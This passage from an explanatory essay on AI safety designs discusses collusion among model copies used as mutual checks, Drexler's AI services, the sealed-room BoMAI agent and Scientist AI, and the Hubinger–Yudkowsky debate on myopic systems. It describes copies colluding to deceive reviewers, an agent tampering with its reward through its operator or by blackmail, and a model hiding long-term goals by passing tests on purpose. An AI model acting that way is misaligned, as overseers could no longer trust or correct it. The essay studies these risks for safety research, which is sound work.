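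They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, but it was still as high as 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval.

The remedy did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, readers became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and used the service more or less depending on how much they liked it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Among learners with the same accuracy, it increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change the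 readers, and they called it extremely crude. The simulation shows that selection can amplify such changes, but not by how much in a real service.

These systems were very small, and little work since then seems to have tested the same effect in large language models. A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that the usual training methods discourage such coordination because they reinforce individual actions. On this view, a model that seeks reward should learn to defect against its copies if its training includes situations of this kind. The commenter expects collusion mainly if developers select among whole policies. That fits Krueger and colleagues' main result, although their Q-learning runs show that selection isn't always necessary.

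Developers informally select among whole models. They compare several versions, keep the one that performs best over weeks of use and train its successor from it. This could favour a model whose earlier answers make its later work easier. But developers compare far fewer than a thousand models, so the effect may be negligible.

### Whether copies collude

Drexler was more optimistic about preventing collusion. He wanted to use several highly capable question-answering systems to check one another, and expected critics to object that the systems would cooperate to deceive people. He replied that collusion is fragile. It becomes harder as the number of systems grows and their knowledge and roles become more diverse, and when a single defector can spoil it. It is also harder when each system makes a single move that the others mostly can't observe, and when the systems have little common knowledge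 of their circumstances.

He thought that good engineering would produce these conditions anyway. Developers would want several different systems to propose answers and others to criticize those answers. They would also apply each fixed system to many separate problems, which would make its decisions "history-blind".

This is a good argument for a varied group of systems, but it doesn't cover identical copies, because Drexler lists similarity as a condition that helps collusion. Using one model for every role is cheap and convenient, so a developer may meet most of his conditions for avoiding collusion but not the condition that the systems differ.

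| Condition that hinders collusion | A thousand calls of one model |
|---|---|
| Many actors | Many calls, but only one policy |
| One defector can spoil it | Helps if chance or different inputs make some calls act differently |
| Diverse knowledge and aims | Prompts can differ, but the weights are the same |
| Single moves that others can't observe | Prevents rewards and punishments between calls, but not reasoning from similarity |
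| Little common knowledge | Each call may be able to predict the others by considering what it would do itself |

How much a single defector matters depends on how independent the calls are. Suppose 100 calls review a misleading answer and any one of them could expose it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the calls all have the same input and the model is deterministic, they all produce the same output, so the other 99 reviews add nothing to the first.

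Having no shared memory prevents one kind of cooperation, in which each side helps the other because it expects to be rewarded or punished later, but it doesn't affect tendencies that calls share through the model's weights. A model that has learned to overlook a certain kind of flaw will also overlook it when acting as a critic, whoever wrote the answer, and the result will look like collusion even if no call aimed to collude.

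Drexler considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and follow a decision theory that leads them to collude. He answered that they would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including critics with opposing roles, and would recognize that deception was risky. If copies of a single model fill every role, the inference that unlike systems exist would be false. The developer therefore has to include at least one reviewer that has different weights and is capable enough to detect the deception.

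Even different models may be less independent than they look, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In the button example, an agent that reasons from similarity needs only a 55% chance that its predecessor chose as it did. Two models from different companies might well agree that often on some questions. But agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they would make the same choice about whether to deceive someone.

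## What designs that limit memory, time or goals guarantee

Drexler's case against collusion is part of a larger proposal to build advanced AI as many separate services instead of one agent with far-reaching aims. Two other designs restrict different properties. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that remembers everything but seeks reward only within the current episode. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without preferring any outcome.

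| Design | Memory between calls | What counts in its horizon | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services | Optional | The present task | A limited one, or none |
| Boxed agent | Everything from earlier episodes | Reward in the present episode | Reward |
| Scientist AI | None apart from its weights | No outcomes in the world | None, if training works as intended |

### Services with limited tasks

In Drexler's model, a service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. One service might translate a contract, another might design a bridge, and a third might develop new services. Together, such services could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent.

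Drexler's argument about instrumental goals starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite it to warn that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but Drexler pointed out that such a system could also have a small one. For example, a system's only goal might be to produce the best bridge design it can by Friday, using at most 1,000 hours of computing. Getting a new data centre after Friday wouldn't help it achieve that goal, and neither would staying switched on. As in the off-switch example, resources and survival are useful to a system only if its goal extends far enough into the future for them to help.

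A stronger optimizer need not be more dangerous under these conditions. Suppose the score is the quality of the design minus 1 point for each hour of computing, and the 400th hour would improve the design by only half a point. A system that is better at maximizing this score is also better at stopping before the 400th hour. But this works only if the score subtracts points for every resource the system can take. If the system could borrow computing power from another department without losing points, the score would not discourage it from doing so.

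Drexler accepted that a whole economy of services could drift towards acquiring resources, and compared this to a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light. Services that attract users and funding spread, even if none of them aims to. This drift is easier to control than an agent's plan because it doesn't involve looking for ways around attempts to block it, although the companies that profit from the services might look for them.

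Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and set out his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He expected companies to remove people from the process for efficiency. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on how another carries it out. The services would then merge into one system that makes decisions, and someone may give it an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

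They differed more over the service that coordinates the others. Ngo thought it would need a broad understanding of the world and very long episodes, because it would have to monitor complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of limited services. If so, they disagree about whether such a system could compete with a unified agent. Ngo doubted that it could, because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

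Drexler replies to the more general worry in his report. A system made of many agents has a different structure from a single agent, and it need not maximize any utility function, because its parts can compete and criticize one another. This shows that a combination of services need not have a long-term goal, but it could still have one. Suppose a company calls a planning service every Monday and scores each plan by its forecast effect on the company's value in ten years. Each call ends within the hour and the service retains nothing from it, yet the year's 52 plans together form a ten-year strategy. Drexler's argument depends on limiting which outcomes count toward the score, and a company could easily limit only how long the service runs.

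After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler reviewed his report in light of language models. He thought his general picture had held up, since people were using general models for many specialized tasks. But a single model had proved capable of a wide range of tasks, so general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he now thought their development likely. He also observed that intelligence emerges in language models without goals, but that a model can readily play the role of a system with goals, and becomes such a system by doing so. A prompt might ask for a bridge design or a plan for world conquest, so a limit on such a model's goals is only as reliable as the control over what goes into its prompts.

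### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues' agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its text to maximize its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

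The design is meant to prevent an agent from taking control of its own reward. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step. An agent with an internet connection might spend 20 steps breaking into the reward system and then give itself 1 in each of the other 80. An agent in the sealed room would have to work through the operator, perhaps by persuading them to run a program outside. Suppose the agent spends a whole episode on this and earns nothing in it, but then gets the maximum reward in every later episode.

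| Sealed room | Reward that counts | Honest work | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One episode | 60 | 80 |
| Yes | Ten episodes | 600 | 900 |
| Yes | One episode | 60 | 0 |

The episode limit and the room are both necessary. An agent with access to the outside world can do a lot within an episode, and an agent confined to the room but with a longer horizon can act through the operator and collect the benefit later. With both restrictions, the operator has given all the rewards that count before the agent's output can affect anything outside. The argument doesn't require the agent to forget anything, and the agent learns from every earlier episode.

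But an agent chooses actions that it predicts will bring reward, and its predictions may be wrong. BoMAI considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and plans with the most probable one. In one hypothesis, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit the evidence equally well. Under the second, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that changes the stored number after the operator leaves. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee that the agent will behave as hoped. The same caution applies to the diagram behind MONA.

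Their remedy is to make such hypotheses less probable from the start. Each world-model receives a prior weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model can use to calculate what happens during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens has to keep track only of the room. A model in which outside events change the current rewards has to keep track of those events too, which should take more cells. With β = 0.1, and everything else equal, 20 extra cells make a model 10²⁰ times less probable at the start.

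The main safety theorem concerns "benign" world-models, in which the reward does not depend on outside events that the agent causes during the same episode. The probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0, so a developer can make this as close to certain as they like by choosing a severe enough penalty. Another theorem, about ability, shows that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the agent's actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

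These results depend on the strong assumptions that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the last assumption from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it is far from a test of the assumption itself.

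The larger gap is that the theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", after an unspecified number of episodes, and one bad episode before then could be enough to cause the harm it is meant to rule out. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, particularly if the mentor demonstrates what opening the door does, but *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal claims about this period. The agent also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

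An unambitious agent can still do damage. The operator rewards answers that seem convincing, so the agent has a reason to make a wrong answer convincing if the operator can't tell that it's wrong. If the answer were a faulty cancer treatment, the operator would then take it out of the room in their notes. Cohen and colleagues hope people could find such errors by asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens harm outside the room unless it receives a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing there. That works if the operator recognizes which of their actions would carry out the threat.

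### A predictor without preferences

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness, and think a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, greatly reduces the affordances and aims to eliminate the goals. One part generates theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit well. The other part estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories.

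One intended use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose a theory with a weight of 90% gives a proposed action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a theory with a weight of 10% gives it a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 4.1%, so a check that rejects anything above 1% would stop the action. A check that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

The system keeps no memory between queries, and asking the same question twice gives the same result. In *Introducing LawZero*, a post about the nonprofit developing the design, Bengio describes the aim as a "memoryless and state-less" AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this should prevent goals. In their view, a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, so a system needs a persistent state to keep track of it.

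This is true only if "persistent state" includes the weights, which Scientist AI also has and which could encode a goal that persists across queries. Clearing the memory still makes it harder for a system with a hidden goal to accumulate information about its situation. The system would have to rely on what each query reveals, so Bengio and colleagues recommend that queries not mention the AI itself.

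The training objective does more to keep goals out. Suppose the evidence supports a probability *p* and the system reports *q*. Under the usual logarithmic score, its expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported probability q equals the true probability p, so the system gains nothing by misreporting. If the developer gave the first outcome double weight, the best report would be 2p / (1 + p), and a true probability of 30% would be reported as about 46%. Bengio and colleagues give this kind of double weighting as an example of a preference.

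When a forecast affects the event it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this week. If the figure is below 50%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 10%. If it is higher, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be correct. A system that aims only at accuracy could publish either one, even though publishing the second would make the bank likely to fail.

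Bengio and colleagues propose instead asking the counterfactual question of how likely the bank is to fail if the system's answer has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it at once. That question has a single answer, 20%. A second copy of the system can then estimate whether showing the answer to people would cause harm, without changing the answer. However, the forecast may be wrong for the world in which people read it. If the bank publishes the 20%, the actual chance becomes 10%.

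The hypothetical also has to be possible according to what the system has learned. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), which is 0/0, and so undefined, if X is impossible. If X is merely very unlikely, a tiny error can change the answer completely. For example, if P(X) is 2 × 10⁻¹² and P(X and Y) is 10⁻¹², the correct answer is 50%, but an error of 10⁻¹² in P(X and Y) could change it to 0 or 100%. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions with premises like these. That may limit the counterfactual method, because a system used every day will have plenty of evidence that people read its answers.

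A system trained for long-term accuracy could have a more general reason to interfere, since it would do better in a more predictable world. Scientist AI therefore learns from fixed data and receives no reward for what happens after it answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, makes this a formal requirement. The training objective, the rule for updating the system and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not favour a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. It is sensible to include the choice among versions, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection among learners could bring back an incentive that each learner's own training had removed. A company would also have to avoid choosing which version to keep by its effect on sales.

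Goals could also enter through the training text, which includes many people who lie and pursue their own interests. To prevent this, the designers label a statement as something that somebody wrote and treat its truth as a separate question. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor then has no incentive to imitate the people it reads about. Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without. Under the same length penalty that Orseau and colleagues used, 10 extra bits would make such a theory 1,024 times less probable. This argument is about the theories, though, and a neural network that only approximates the correct probabilities could have faults that no theory describes.

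Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training will not reach the ideal solution exactly. They also proposed a short-term version, adapted from an existing language model, that would not have the same protection against imitating people. In 2025, researchers had tried the full design's methods only on fairly small, specialized problems, so the guarantees apply to a system that nobody had built at full scale.

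Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next question. The program then holds the goal and the memory, while the predictor supplies the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

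### Far-sighted plans and short-sighted goals

Bengio and colleagues warn that asking Scientist AI for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thought a system could produce a plan that works over many years without caring about those years.

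He proposed systems whose objective concerns only their next output, not its consequences. His main example was a system that tries to output whatever HCH would. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. If HCH would produce a thirty-year plan, the system has to reason about those thirty years, but only to work out what HCH would output.

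Suppose the five-room robot gets a point for making the same move as an expert and nothing for reaching a room. To predict the expert's move, it calculates that room 5, three moves away, has a reward of 10, and it goes right because the expert would. If it then learns that this expert always goes left from room 2, it goes left too, although it still has the information about the 10. A robot with the goal of getting the 10 would go right in both cases.

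Hubinger thought such an objective would also remove the motive to seize more computing power to imitate HCH better, because the attempt would be an output that HCH presumably would not have produced. He accepted that other conditions were needed, including a decision theory that ignores reasoning from similarity and a way to stop the system from creating other agents with longer horizons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied with the example of designing a system of microscopic machines that has to produce the right effects over hours and days. In his view, the far-sightedness lies in the problem, so it doesn't matter whether the parts that solve it are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a transistor contains no model of the future. Another participant summarized this as a kind of conservation law, in which a system whose plans succeed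 in bringing about specifically chosen distant consequences must have reasoned about distant consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary.

Hubinger agreed with it too, but said it did not affect his proposal, which was for a single system that reasons about the distant future without having goals there. These positions are consistent because such a system, like the climate model that predicts decades ahead, would not choose its outputs for their distant effects. The conservation law therefore rules out short-sighted reasoning, but it allows a system whose goals concern only near-term outcomes.

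The participant who had stated the law replied that, in practice, a system that understands distant consequences well enough to plan for them will by default come to pursue some of them, and then has a reason to deceive its developers. Hubinger accepted that this might happen by default but not that it had to. He claimed only that a fairly simple kind of system without this tendency exists. Getting training to produce one was a separate step, which he thought was the hard part.

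Another participant, speaking for what they took to be Yudkowsky's view, argued that a system that accurately imitates a powerful planner will also imitate any deception the planner would use, and that an imitation too poor to include the deception will probably be too poor to include the useful planning. Hubinger answered that the system should imitate only something that would not deceive anyone. Developers could not run HCH itself, because it would take far too much computation, and he suspected that even a perfect imitation of it would not be capable enough for the most important tasks. He had other objectives in mind for those tasks, but these also raise the question of whether their targets are safe.

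Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could make an accurate enough copy of a trustworthy person in time. He expected such imitations to be imperfect, and thought that using them for vast amounts of work would be fatal. Hubinger agreed that imitating someone's behaviour was unsafe without further guarantees, because training might produce a system with a different objective that happened to lead to similar behaviour.

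Hubinger seems to have the better argument about whether such a system is possible in principle, since the conservation law does not require a system to pursue what it can predict. Yudkowsky's doubts about building one are harder to answer. A developer could test the system on cases where the process it imitates makes a known mistake, as with the expert who always goes left, and see whether the system repeats the mistake or corrects it to get a better outcome. But nobody can run HCH to find out what mistakes it would make, and a system with a hidden long-term goal might repeat the mistake on purpose if it recognized the test.
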